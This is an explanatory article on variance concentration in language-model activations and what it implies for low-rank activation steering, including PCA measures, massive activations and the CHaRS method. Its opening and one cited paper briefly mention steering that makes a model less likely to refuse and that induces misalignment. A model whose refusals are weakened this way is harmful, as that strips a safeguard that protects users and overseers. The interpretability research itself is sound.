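# Variance Concentration in Language Model Activations and Low-Rank Steering

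## What do explained variance and low-rank steering mean?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights, the parameters set by training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, which encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. To steer the model, a researcher alters those numbers while the model runs, most often by adding one fixed list to them. This can make the model's text more cheerful, for example, or make the model less likely to refuse a request.

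A language model represents each token at each layer as an activation, a vector h with d entries. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, d is 1,024; in Llama-3-8B it is 4,096. Steering researchers usually take h from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. A vector with 4,096 entries can be pushed in many directions, so steering would be easier if only a few of them mattered. Researchers usually call this possibility "low-rank". The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions needed to express its columns, and a low-rank matrix needs few. The term is ambiguous because researchers apply it to several different matrices.

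### Variance along a direction

Let h be a token's activation vector at one layer, let μ be the mean of h over many tokens, and let the covariance Σ be the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, a d-by-d matrix. For any direction u of length one, uᵀΣu is the variance of the activations along u, which is their average squared distance from the mean in that direction. Principal component analysis finds the u that maximizes this variance, then the best u at right angles to the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the result as a set of uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. The directions, called principal components, are eigenvectors of Σ. Multiplying one of them by Σ scales it by its eigenvalue λ, which equals the variance along that component.

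The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so the first k components account for a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), called the explained variance. "Explained" refers to reconstruction, not causation. When the share is high, the first k coordinates of each activation are enough to rebuild the data with little squared error. If the variance were spread evenly across a 4,096-dimensional space, each component would hold about 0.02% of it, so a first component with 5% would be far above an even share.

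Suppose an activation had only five dimensions, and the eigenvalues were 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first component explains 90% of the variance, and the first two explain 94%. Two other measures estimate how many directions are in use. The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares, which gives 100² / 8,130, or about 1.23. The effective rank treats the shares 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 as probabilities and takes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ≈ 0.453. It then raises e to that power, which gives about 1.57.

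Both counts range from 1, when all the variance lies on one line, to d, when it is spread evenly across all dimensions. If exactly K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both counts equal K. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the participation ratio is never larger than the entropy-based count. The two differ because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which reduces the influence of the small ones. The four small eigenvalues here contribute only 30 of the 8,130 in its denominator, but nearly four-fifths of the entropy.

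Without the largest eigenvalue, the remaining eigenvalues are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The new first component explains 40% of their variance, the participation ratio is 3.33 and the effective rank is about 3.60, both out of a possible 4. Removing the top component therefore changes the data from nearly one-dimensional to close to evenly spread. If the top component turned out to be an artifact, or useless for steering, the 90% figure would be no guide to the remaining components.

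Published effective ranks also differ in whether they normalize the eigenvalues of the covariance or the singular values of the data matrix. For centered data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots reduces a dominant direction's share of the total, which raises the effective rank from 1.57 to about 3.3 in the five-dimensional example. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, computed both versions for layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B with the same data and centering, and got 1.06 from eigenvalues and about 121 from singular values.

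*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses singular values of centered activations. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies the singular-value formula directly to each batch's activation matrix and averages over batches. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses eigenvalues but divides both counts by the number of eigenvalues, so a participation ratio of 1.23 out of 5 becomes 0.25. I don't think any of these choices is a mistake, but the resulting numbers can't be compared directly.

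### Adding a vector

The simplest form of steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Every later layer then computes from the shifted activation. In EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), a positive α strengthens the concept v represents and a negative α suppresses it.

The standard way to compute v is difference-in-means. A researcher picks a behavior and collects pairs of texts that differ in it, for example the same multiple-choice question followed by an answer that shows the behavior in one text and an answer that doesn't in the other. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at one layer, h₊ with the behavior and h₋ without it. The difference within a pair is Δ = h₊ − h₋. The steering vector is the average of these differences, δ, which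 equals the average h₊ minus the average h₋.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that δ is the best constant shift in one specific sense: it minimizes the average squared distance between the shifted negative activation h₋ + v and its positive partner h₊. A short expansion shows why:

E‖Δ − v‖² = ‖δ − v‖² + tr Σ_Δ

Here E is the average over pairs, Σ_Δ is the covariance of the differences, and tr is the trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Only the first term depends on v, and it is zero when v = δ. The second term is the error that no constant vector can remove. The theorem is only about distances between activations, so it does not establish whether a model whose activations have moved closer to the positive ones will also behave like the positive examples.

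An intervention is rank-one if the matrix of its displacements has rank one, where each row is one token's steered activation minus its original activation. Under additive steering, every row is a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank one. This holds even if the steering strength varies by token. For example, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the strength to the length of each token's activation. Directional ablation is also rank-one, because it subtracts from h its component along v.

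A rank-k intervention changes an activation h to h + Vc(h), where V contains k independent directions and c(h) gives their k coefficients. The coefficients must depend on h because adding several vectors with fixed weights is the same as adding one vector, their weighted sum.

This makes "low-rank" steering methods easy to misread. Xenos and colleagues find a subspace of k dimensions, with 32 as a suggested default, project a mean difference onto it, and add the single projected vector to the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracts the top k eigenvectors of the activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its base model, combines them with weights based on their explained variance, and rescales the sum to the length of the ordinary mean difference. In both cases the intervention is rank-one, and k is the number of dimensions used to build the vector.

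*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes along several directions. It adds an average steering vector and a combination of L principal components whose coefficients depend on where the current activation lies, so its displacements can span up to L + 1 dimensions.

### Four matrices, four questions

The low-rank claims in this literature concern four matrices. E again means an average, and the third column gives what it runs over.

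| Matrix | Formula | Averaged over | Steering question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation covariance | Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] | ordinary tokens | Along which directions do activations normally vary? |
| Difference covariance | Σ_Δ = E[(Δ − δ)(Δ − δ)ᵀ] | contrasting pairs | How far do single pairs depart from the average difference, and in which directions? |
| Steering covariance | Σᵥ = E[(v − v̄)(v − v̄)ᵀ], with v̄ the mean vector | a collection of steering vectors | How many directions, beyond their mean, does the collection need? |
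| Sensitivity matrix | G = JᵀHJ | possible next tokens, at one activation | How much does a small push in a given direction change the prediction? |

It is tempting to read the second matrix off the first. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, give the identity that rules this out. For paired activations U and V,

Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

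The last two terms depend on how the members of a pair vary together, which can't be determined from either class alone. Suppose both classes have the same covariance matrix, with eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*, the four terms cancel and the covariance of the differences is zero. If the partners are uncorrelated, the two class covariances add, and the eigenvalues are 180, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

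The zero case is ideal for steering because one vector then maps every negative activation exactly onto its partner. Let v\* have length 2 and lie along the fifth axis, where the activations vary least. Pooling equal numbers of activations from the two classes raises the variance along that axis from 1 to 2 and doesn't change the variance along the others. The first principal component of the pooled activations still explains about 89% of the variance, but it is orthogonal to v\*, the only vector that works. Real models may not look like this. The example shows only that the activation covariance can be concentrated even when a perfect steering vector lies along its smallest component.

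A steering covariance depends on which vectors the researcher collects, such as one per behavior or one per prompt. Abdullaev and colleagues group each of two contrasting sets of activations into K clusters, then take the vector from every cluster center aᵢ in one set to every center bⱼ in the other. They weight these vectors by a transport plan, a soft matching of clusters that keeps the total squared movement small. The covariance of the weighted vectors has rank at most 2K − 2 for any model, so we learn nothing about the model from finding that it is low-rank.

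Unlike the other three matrices, the sensitivity matrix G comes from derivatives. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds it in two steps. First, a small push ε to the activation h at one layer shifts the final activation by approximately Jε, where the Jacobian J holds the derivatives of the final activation with respect to h. Second, the matrix H converts this shift into a change in the predicted next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Together, the steps give a change of about ½ εᵀGε, where G = JᵀHJ.

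Wang and colleagues argue that additive methods implicitly replace G with the identity matrix, as if a push of a given length changed the prediction equally in every direction. The activation covariance does not determine how large G is in any direction. In the five-dimensional example, G could be zero along the first axis, which has 90% of the variance, and pushing along that axis would then, to this order, leave the prediction unchanged. G could also be largest along that axis.

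Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiply the Jacobians of successive layers and compute an effective rank from the squared singular values of the product. This rank measures how many directions of a push still affect the final activation. It is related to G but leaves out the final conversion into probabilities.

### When the mean looks like a component

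All the covariances above measure spread around a mean. An analyst who skips the subtraction works instead with the uncentered second moment M, the average of hhᵀ. To see how the two relate, write h as μ + (h − μ) and multiply out. The cross terms average to zero, because h − μ does, and what remains is

M = μμᵀ + Σ

The term μμᵀ has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. A long mean can therefore produce a dominant "component" by itself.

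Suppose the covariance has eigenvalues 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its first component explains 29% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 4.26 out of 5, so the spread is fairly even. Now let the mean have squared length 86 and point along one of the two directions with variance 4. The eigenvalues of M are then 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1. This is the same spectrum as in the first example, and the first component again accounts for 90% of the total, but here 86 of the 90 comes from the mean rather than from differences among the activations.

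A large mean can produce at most one spurious dominant component. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) shows that the j-th eigenvalue of the centered matrix Σ lies between the j-th and (j + 1)-th eigenvalues of the uncentered matrix M. So if the second eigenvalue of M is large, the first eigenvalue of Σ is at least as large.

The problem arises in practice. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first uncentered component of real data is almost parallel to the mean. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how alike language models' answers are, centers its text embeddings before counting dimensions; without centering, the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Users may not notice whether their software centers the data. Honeine points out that in the R language, one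 common way to compute principal components subtracts the mean and another does not. Even after centering, one direction can still dominate. In Wang's measurements, the layer with an effective rank of 1.06 was already centered, and one direction still held 99.5% of its variance.

For steering, the identity matters most when the data are differences. The uncentered second moment of the paired differences is δδᵀ + Σ_Δ, so "the first principal component of the differences" can refer to two very different vectors. Without centering, it lies close to the difference-in-means vector when δ is large enough. Centering removes δ, so the component becomes the direction in which the differences vary most. In the ideal case where every difference equals v\*, the differences have no variance and the centered component is undefined, as Im and Li note, although the mean recovers v\* exactly.

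Keeping the mean is sometimes the right choice. Xenos and colleagues measure every class of examples from a common center, the average of all the class means, and use the class's full scatter Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where δ_c is the offset of the class mean from that center. An unwanted class then counts against a direction if its examples vary along that direction or lie far from the center along it. For the matrix H, however, the mean has to be removed, because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. H is the covariance of the vectors that turn the final activation into a score for each possible token, with each vector weighted by its token's current predicted probability.

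When a spectrum falls off steeply, a few principal components hold most of the variance of a model's activations. To conclude that a few directions also suffice to control the model's behavior, one needs to know whether the directions that distinguish behaviors lie among those components, and whether the model's output responds to a push along them. This further evidence is needed because explained variance describes the activation covariance, not the effects of interventions.

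## Is activation variance concentrated in a few principal components?

In the middle layers of many language models, one principal component accounts for more than 90% of the activation variance. Most of that variance usually comes from a few tokens, often fewer than one in fifty, whose activations have far larger norms than the rest. Without those tokens, the first component's share typically falls below 15%, and in some models hundreds of components are then needed to account for half of the variance. Spectra in this section are of the activation covariance unless otherwise noted.

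### Measurements by model and layer

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied how 25 models encode words and grammar. They recorded the activations of individual words in English sentences and counted how many principal components are needed to explain a given share of the variance. The table gives their counts for 50% and 90%.

| Model | Dimensions | First layer (50% / 90%) | Middle layer (50% / 90%) | Last layer (50% / 90%) |
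|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,600 | 113 / 838 | 1 / 1 | 118 / 914 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 835 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1,952 | 1 / 1 | 96 / 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 216 / 1,129 | 8 / 794 | 11 / 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 1,722 | 240 / 2,051 | 35 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 1,772 | 310 / 2,279 | 41 / 1,550 |

Whether a few principal components hold most of the variance depends on the model and the layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2-XL, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, a single component is enough to explain 90% of the variance, although the first and last layers of these models need hundreds or thousands. Llama and OLMo have no layer where one component dominates like this, but their variance is still uneven. Llama's middle layer needs 240 components to explain half the variance, compared with 2,048 if the variance were spread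 equally over 4,096 dimensions. That is still more than a few, and reaching 90% takes another 1,800.

The models that collapse also have very large individual activations in their middle layers. The largest reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas Li and Subramani found maxima of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) computed the spectrum at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 768 dimensions, using about 65,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They also ran the same text through three untrained copies of the model with random weights. Layers are numbered from zero.

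| Where in Pythia-160M | First component | Second component | First component, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 4.1–4.4% |
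| After final normalization | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.9–4.1% |

The first component's share of the variance rises from 21% to 93% within two layers, stays near 93% through layer 6, and then declines unevenly. In the untrained copies, it stays between 3.7% and 5.0%. The architecture and the text alone don't produce a dominant component, so it must result from something the model learns in training.

At layer 6, the second component holds 0.7% of the total variance, which is about 9% of what the first component leaves over. So one direction has far more variance than any other, and the rest is fairly spread out, much like the five-dimensional example with eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

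Variance concentration depends on the layer in larger models too. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component explains 93 to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at layer 23, the last.

### How a few huge values produce a dominant component

Sun and colleagues described the cause in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). A massive activation is a very large value in a few coordinates, at a few tokens, that stays mostly the same regardless of the input text. The affected tokens also receive a lot of attention. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to one, and heads often put most of that weight on one uninformative token, called an attention sink. Early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, write the large values that mark such a token.

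A short calculation shows why this affects the covariance so strongly. Let a fraction q of the tokens be displaced from all the others by a distance s along one direction u, and let T be the total variance of the ordinary tokens. A quantity that equals s with probability q, and zero otherwise, has variance q(1 − q)s². The displaced tokens therefore add q(1 − q)s²uuᵀ to the covariance, which is a matrix of rank one. If the ordinary variance along u is negligible, the first component's share is

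q(1 − q)s² / (q(1 − q)s² + T)

The distance enters as a square, so very rare tokens can dominate if they are far enough away.

In Qwen3-8B, the first component at layer 7 holds 99.7% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations and recomputed the spectrum, the first component's share fell to 2.9%. For 0.8% of the tokens to raise the share to 99.7%, by the formula, s must be about 200 times √T. This means these tokens lie about 200 times as far from the mean of the ordinary tokens as an ordinary token typically does. They are also a clearly separate group, since cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8%.

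The formula also predicts that the share falls as texts get longer if each text contains a fixed number of massive tokens, because they make up a smaller fraction of a longer text. For Pythia-160M at layer 6, Delisle and Tan report that the first component's share is 87.6% with chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% with 512 tokens and 33.0% with 2,049 tokens. Starting from the 128-token figure and assuming the same number of massive tokens in every chunk, the formula gives 64% and 31% for the longer chunks, close to the measured values. Two researchers can therefore get very different spectra from the same layer of the same model if one uses short prompts and the other uses long documents.

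Image models allow a more direct test of the mechanism, because researchers can add extra tokens to hold the large values. DINOv2, which splits images into patches and treats them like tokens, also develops a few patches whose activations have very large norms, and its first principal component accounts for 96.2% of the variance across patches. A version trained with "registers", extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, keeps these large values out of the patches, and its first component accounts for 4.0% of the variance.

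### Which tokens are responsible

In several language models, the massive activations occur almost entirely on the first token. Delisle and Tan tested this by refitting the principal components at each model's middle layer without the first position or special tokens, such as the marker that some models add at the start of every text.

| Model | First component, all tokens | First component, without first position and special tokens |
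|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token of each text removes the dominant component in GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B's normal configuration. It barely changes the results for Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B, presumably because other tokens also have massive activations. Filtering by length, as in the Qwen3-8B test, is therefore a safer control.

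The most surprising row is the one for Llama without its beginning marker. Normally the massive activations occur on the marker, so excluding it leaves ordinary tokens. But when Delisle and Tan ran the model without the marker, the first component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position. The large values evidently occur on other tokens when the marker is missing.

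Li and Subramani found that Llama-3.1-8B needs 240 components to explain half of the variance at its middle layer, whereas Delisle and Tan found that one component explains 97% of it. The massive activation at the first position probably accounts for this difference. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying, so their data exclude Llama's beginning-of-text marker. GPT-2 adds no such marker by default, so the first word of a sentence takes the first position, and their data include its massive activation. If this is right, the two groups in the first table differ partly in how their tokenizers begin a text, and less in how they represent words. It would also explain why the largest values that Li and Subramani found in Llama were so modest.

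Chakraborty and colleagues provide a third set of measurements that fits this reading. They profiled eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, pooling all the tokens in their prompts. In the middle layers of all eight, including Llama-8B, the participation ratio and effective rank are both at their lowest possible value, so essentially all the variance lies along one direction. The families differ only in the early layers. In the Qwen models, the variance is widely spread at first and then collapses onto one direction, while the Llama and Mistral models are near the minimum from the first layers onward. Both measures rise again toward the output in all eight models.

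### Rogue dimensions, normalization and clipping

Before the term "massive activations" was in use, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found a related problem in *All Bark and No Bite*. A few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between activations in transformer language models. Suppose two activations both have the value 30 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form orthogonal vectors, each with squared length 100. Their cosine similarity is 900 / 1,000, or 0.9, although they match in only one coordinate. Anyone using cosine similarity to compare the meanings of two words would conclude that the words were nearly synonymous.

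A rogue dimension doesn't necessarily produce a dominant principal component. If the coordinate equals 30 for every token, it is part of the mean, and centering removes it. It contributes to the covariance only if it varies across tokens, as when a few tokens have a value of several thousand and the others don't. The 2021 result therefore applies to measures that keep the mean, while massive activations remain a problem after centering.

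Normalization partly addresses both versions. Transformers rescale each activation before using it, so that all tokens have activations of similar length. 1% of the tokens can then hold only about 1% of the total squared length. This is why the first component's share of the variance in Pythia-160M drops from 64% at the last layer to 6% after the final normalization. Similar rescaling happens at the start of every layer, so the next layer's input varies less along the dominant direction than the raw residual stream suggests.

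Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much of the activation variance lies in single coordinates. Across their eight models, the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), and the top five together hold about 19% (range 4% to 31%). The first principal component holds at least as much variance as any single coordinate.

They then clipped the five most variable coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean and recomputed the participation ratio and the effective rank. The order of the eight models stayed the same on both measures, and the participation ratios were practically unchanged. They conclude that the two measures don't merely reflect outliers.

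I would accept that conclusion for the last layer, which they used by default, but it provides little evidence about the middle layers, where their own spectra have collapsed to one direction. Clipping at three standard deviations is also a weak remedy for massive activations, because the massive values inflate the standard deviation. In the Qwen3-8B example, 0.8% of the tokens lie at distance s, so the standard deviation along that direction is about 0.09s. The clipping limit is then about 0.27s, which is still more than 50 times the typical spread of the ordinary tokens. If the massive values lay in a single coordinate, clipping would lower the first component's share of the variance only from 99.7% to about 96%.

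### What the dominant component carries

Delisle and Tan tested in several ways whether the dominant component reflects the content of the text, in which case its origin in a few tokens might not matter much. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along the first component has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its activation. The component also points in nearly the same direction as the mean activation, with a cosine of 0.95, even though they had centered the data before fitting it. This alignment would be expected if massive tokens were responsible, since they also pull the mean toward themselves.

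They also trained linear classifiers on activations to recognize the sentiment of reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short texts. The table gives accuracy averaged over four such tasks. Random guessing would average about 35%.

| Model | Full activation | First component removed | First component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
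| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction with 99.9% of the variance is nearly useless for these tasks, and the remaining 0.1% contains all the information needed for classification. Predicting the model's uncertainty about the next token gives a similar result. Across eight models, the first component accounts for 2 to 6% of the variation in that uncertainty, and a linear fit to the other directions accounts for 60 to 78%.

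The model still needs the component. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's coordinate along it with the average coordinate and measured the loss, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual next token. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, which means the model no longer works. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Doing the same to a random direction barely changed the loss.

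They then replaced each token's coordinate with the average for its position in the text. The loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and at 3.93 in GPT-2, so these two models need the large value at the first token but don't need it to vary with the text. Qwen-2.5-7B's loss still rose, to 4.44, perhaps because its massive tokens don't always occur at the same positions. The component therefore acts mostly as a constant that the model depends on, and it carries almost no information about what the text means.

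The feed-forward layer that writes the component is just as critical. When Delisle and Tan removed the component from the output of a single early feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the correct coordinate at the middle layer did not help, because the layers in between had already computed with the wrong input. In Pythia-160M, the most sensitive feed-forward layer they tested is in layer 3, where the first component reaches 93% of the variance.

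A high explained variance can also hide poor reconstruction of everything else. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for a recognizable concept. Let w be the first component's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction of the total is then a weighted average:

total error = w × (error along the first component) + (1 − w) × (error in the rest)

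An autoencoder reproduces the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. When w is close to one, the second term is also small, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the other components badly. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Explained variance would be just as misleading for a low-rank approximation used in steering. Keeping only the first component would preserve 99.9% of the variance in that model but discard almost everything about sentiment, topic and emotion.

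### The spectrum beyond the first component

Apart from the outliers, the variance is spread unevenly across many directions. Researchers often describe it with a power law, λₖ ∝ k^(−α), where λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue. This is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. The exponent α largely determines whether a few components can explain most of the variance. For a pure power law over 4,096 components, the shares of variance are as follows.

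| Exponent α | First component | First ten | Components for 50% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7% | 11% | about 510 | about 2,960 |
| 1.0 | 11% | 33% | 48 | about 1,680 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 77% | 2 | 48 |

When α is above 1, the sum of k^(−α) converges, so the first ten components keep a fixed share of the variance however many dimensions the model has. When α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so the share of any fixed number of components shrinks toward zero as models get wider. Li and Subramani's counts for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 240 and 2,051, fall between those in the first two rows.

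Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, fitted such exponents to language models they trained themselves, with 12, 36 and 48 layers. They fitted the line only to middle ranks, from 100 to 200 in the smallest models and from 400 to 800 in the largest. Massive activations don't distort this estimate, because a huge first eigenvalue lowers the normalized share of all the others by the same factor, which doesn't change the slope. Early in training, the exponents were mostly between about 0.6 and 1.0. Spectra with exponents in that range have a long tail, and a few components don't explain most of their variance.

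The exponent also depends on how a model is trained. Liu and colleagues trained copies of the same architecture with different batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights) until all of them reached the same loss. The copies had systematically different spectra, while changing only the random seed had a much smaller effect. The exponent early in training also predicted how efficiently a model would learn. Within an architecture, runs with flatter tails needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. In the 36-layer models, however, this correlation was weak or inconsistent in the early and middle layers and strongest in the deepest layer they recorded.

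In feed-forward layers, the covariance spectrum of the hidden vector changes with its width. These layers expand each activation into a larger hidden vector before projecting it back into the residual stream. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small Llama-style models with hidden vectors one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. The entropy-based effective rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07 across three model sizes. The participation ratio grew much more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60, and varied a lot between layers. Jha and Reagen interpret this as "tail-first growth", in which extra width mostly adds low-variance directions and hardly enlarges the group of dominant ones.

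A power-law spectrum with α between 0.5 and 1 would produce this pattern, because in a wide layer the effective rank would grow in proportion to the width D while the participation ratio would grow as D^(2 − 2α). The measured participation ratio exponents of 0.41 to 0.60 would correspond to α between 0.7 and 0.8. This is only a consistency check, since the participation ratio fits are loose. A single dominant component could also keep the participation ratio low, but it would slow the growth of the effective rank too, and that growth was close to proportional.

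### Do word frequencies explain the decay?

One explanation for power-law spectra starts from language itself. A few words are extremely common and most are rare, and the frequency of the k-th most common word falls off roughly as a power of k, a regularity known as Zipf's law. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, turn this into a theorem about input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Let token k have frequency pₖ and an embedding vₖ of length one. The matrix they study is

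M = Σₖ pₖ vₖvₖᵀ

M is the uncentered second moment of the embeddings, although Huang and colleagues call it a covariance. If the embeddings were exactly orthogonal, multiplying M by vₖ would give pₖvₖ, because the other terms would vanish. Each token's embedding would then be an eigenvector with the token's frequency as its eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues would follow Zipf's law. Huang and colleagues assume instead that the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, with inner products of order 1/√d, and that frequencies fall as k^(−α) with α greater than 1. They prove that, as the dimension d grows, the leading eigenvalues follow the same power law. The singular values of the data matrix scale as the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they fall as k^(−α/2).

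The untrained copies of Pythia-160M are a good test case because random embeddings are nearly orthogonal and have similar lengths. Their first component holds 4.5 to 4.9% of the variance at the embedding. This roughly matches the frequency of "the", the most common word in English, which makes up about one word in twenty. Neither paper makes this comparison.

The argument is less secure for the tail of the spectrum. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its embedding has dimensions, so most tokens can't have their own orthogonal direction. If the inner products between token directions are about 1/√d, a worst-case bound allows each eigenvalue to shift by about 1/√d of the total. That is 1.6% when d is 4,096, and only a few tokens have a frequency above 1.6%.

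Word frequencies alone don't determine the spectrum in deeper layers either. Liu and colleagues measured all their models on the same held-out text, so token frequencies were the same for every model, and still found different exponents for different batch sizes. Word frequencies also cannot account for the dominant component in Pythia-160M, since the untrained copies processed the same text and did not have one. At most, the theorem explains the spectrum that enters the network, and training then reshapes it.

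A few components therefore explain most of the variance in the middle layers of many models, provided the sample includes the massive tokens and the activations are not rescaled. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this concentration comes from about 1% of the tokens. To check whether the other tokens also show it in a new model, a researcher can remove the tokens whose activations are many times longer than the median, subtract the new mean and recompute the spectrum. In Qwen3-8B, the first component then explains 2.9% of the variance at layer 7, 2.5% at layer 18 and 7.9% at layer 30. These shares are still far above the 0.02% or so that each component would explain if the variance were spread evenly, so the remaining activations still have structure to study.

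## Why must some steering covariances have low rank?

The dominant component in Pythia-160M comes from training. Some other low-rank results in the steering literature would hold for any model, even one with random weights, because they concern matrices built from a small number of vectors. The main example is the steering covariance in Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS), the clustering method of Abdullaev and colleagues. With K clusters on each side, this covariance has rank at most 2K − 2.

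### How CHaRS chooses a shift

Difference-in-means moves every activation by the same vector δ. Abdullaev and colleagues start from a case where this is optimal, in which the source activations (those with the behavior to be removed) and the target activations form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The optimal transport map, which carries one cloud onto the other with the least total squared movement, is then h → h + δ. But a concept's activations may form several clusters, and then a single shift can be right on average but wrong for every cluster. When the team clustered Gemma-2-9B's activations for harmful instructions, the clusters had recognizable themes, such as fraud, misinformation and malware.

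CHaRS therefore blends many cluster-to-cluster shifts, in four steps.

1. Run k-means clustering separately on the source and target activations. This gives source centroids a₁, …, a_K and target centroids b₁, …, b_K. Let pᵢ be the share of source activations in cluster i, and qⱼ the share of target activations in cluster j.
2. Find a transport plan P, a K-by-K table of weights. Row i must add up to pᵢ and column j to qⱼ. Among all such tables, choose the one that minimizes Σ Pᵢⱼ‖bⱼ − aᵢ‖² plus an entropy penalty, which spreads each source cluster over several targets.
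3. For every pair of clusters, form the steering vector vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ.
4. While the model runs, shift each activation h by αv̂(h), where

v̂(h) = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ) vᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ k(h, aᵢ)

The kernel k(h, aᵢ) = exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) is larger for source centroids near h, so nearby clusters have more influence on the shift.

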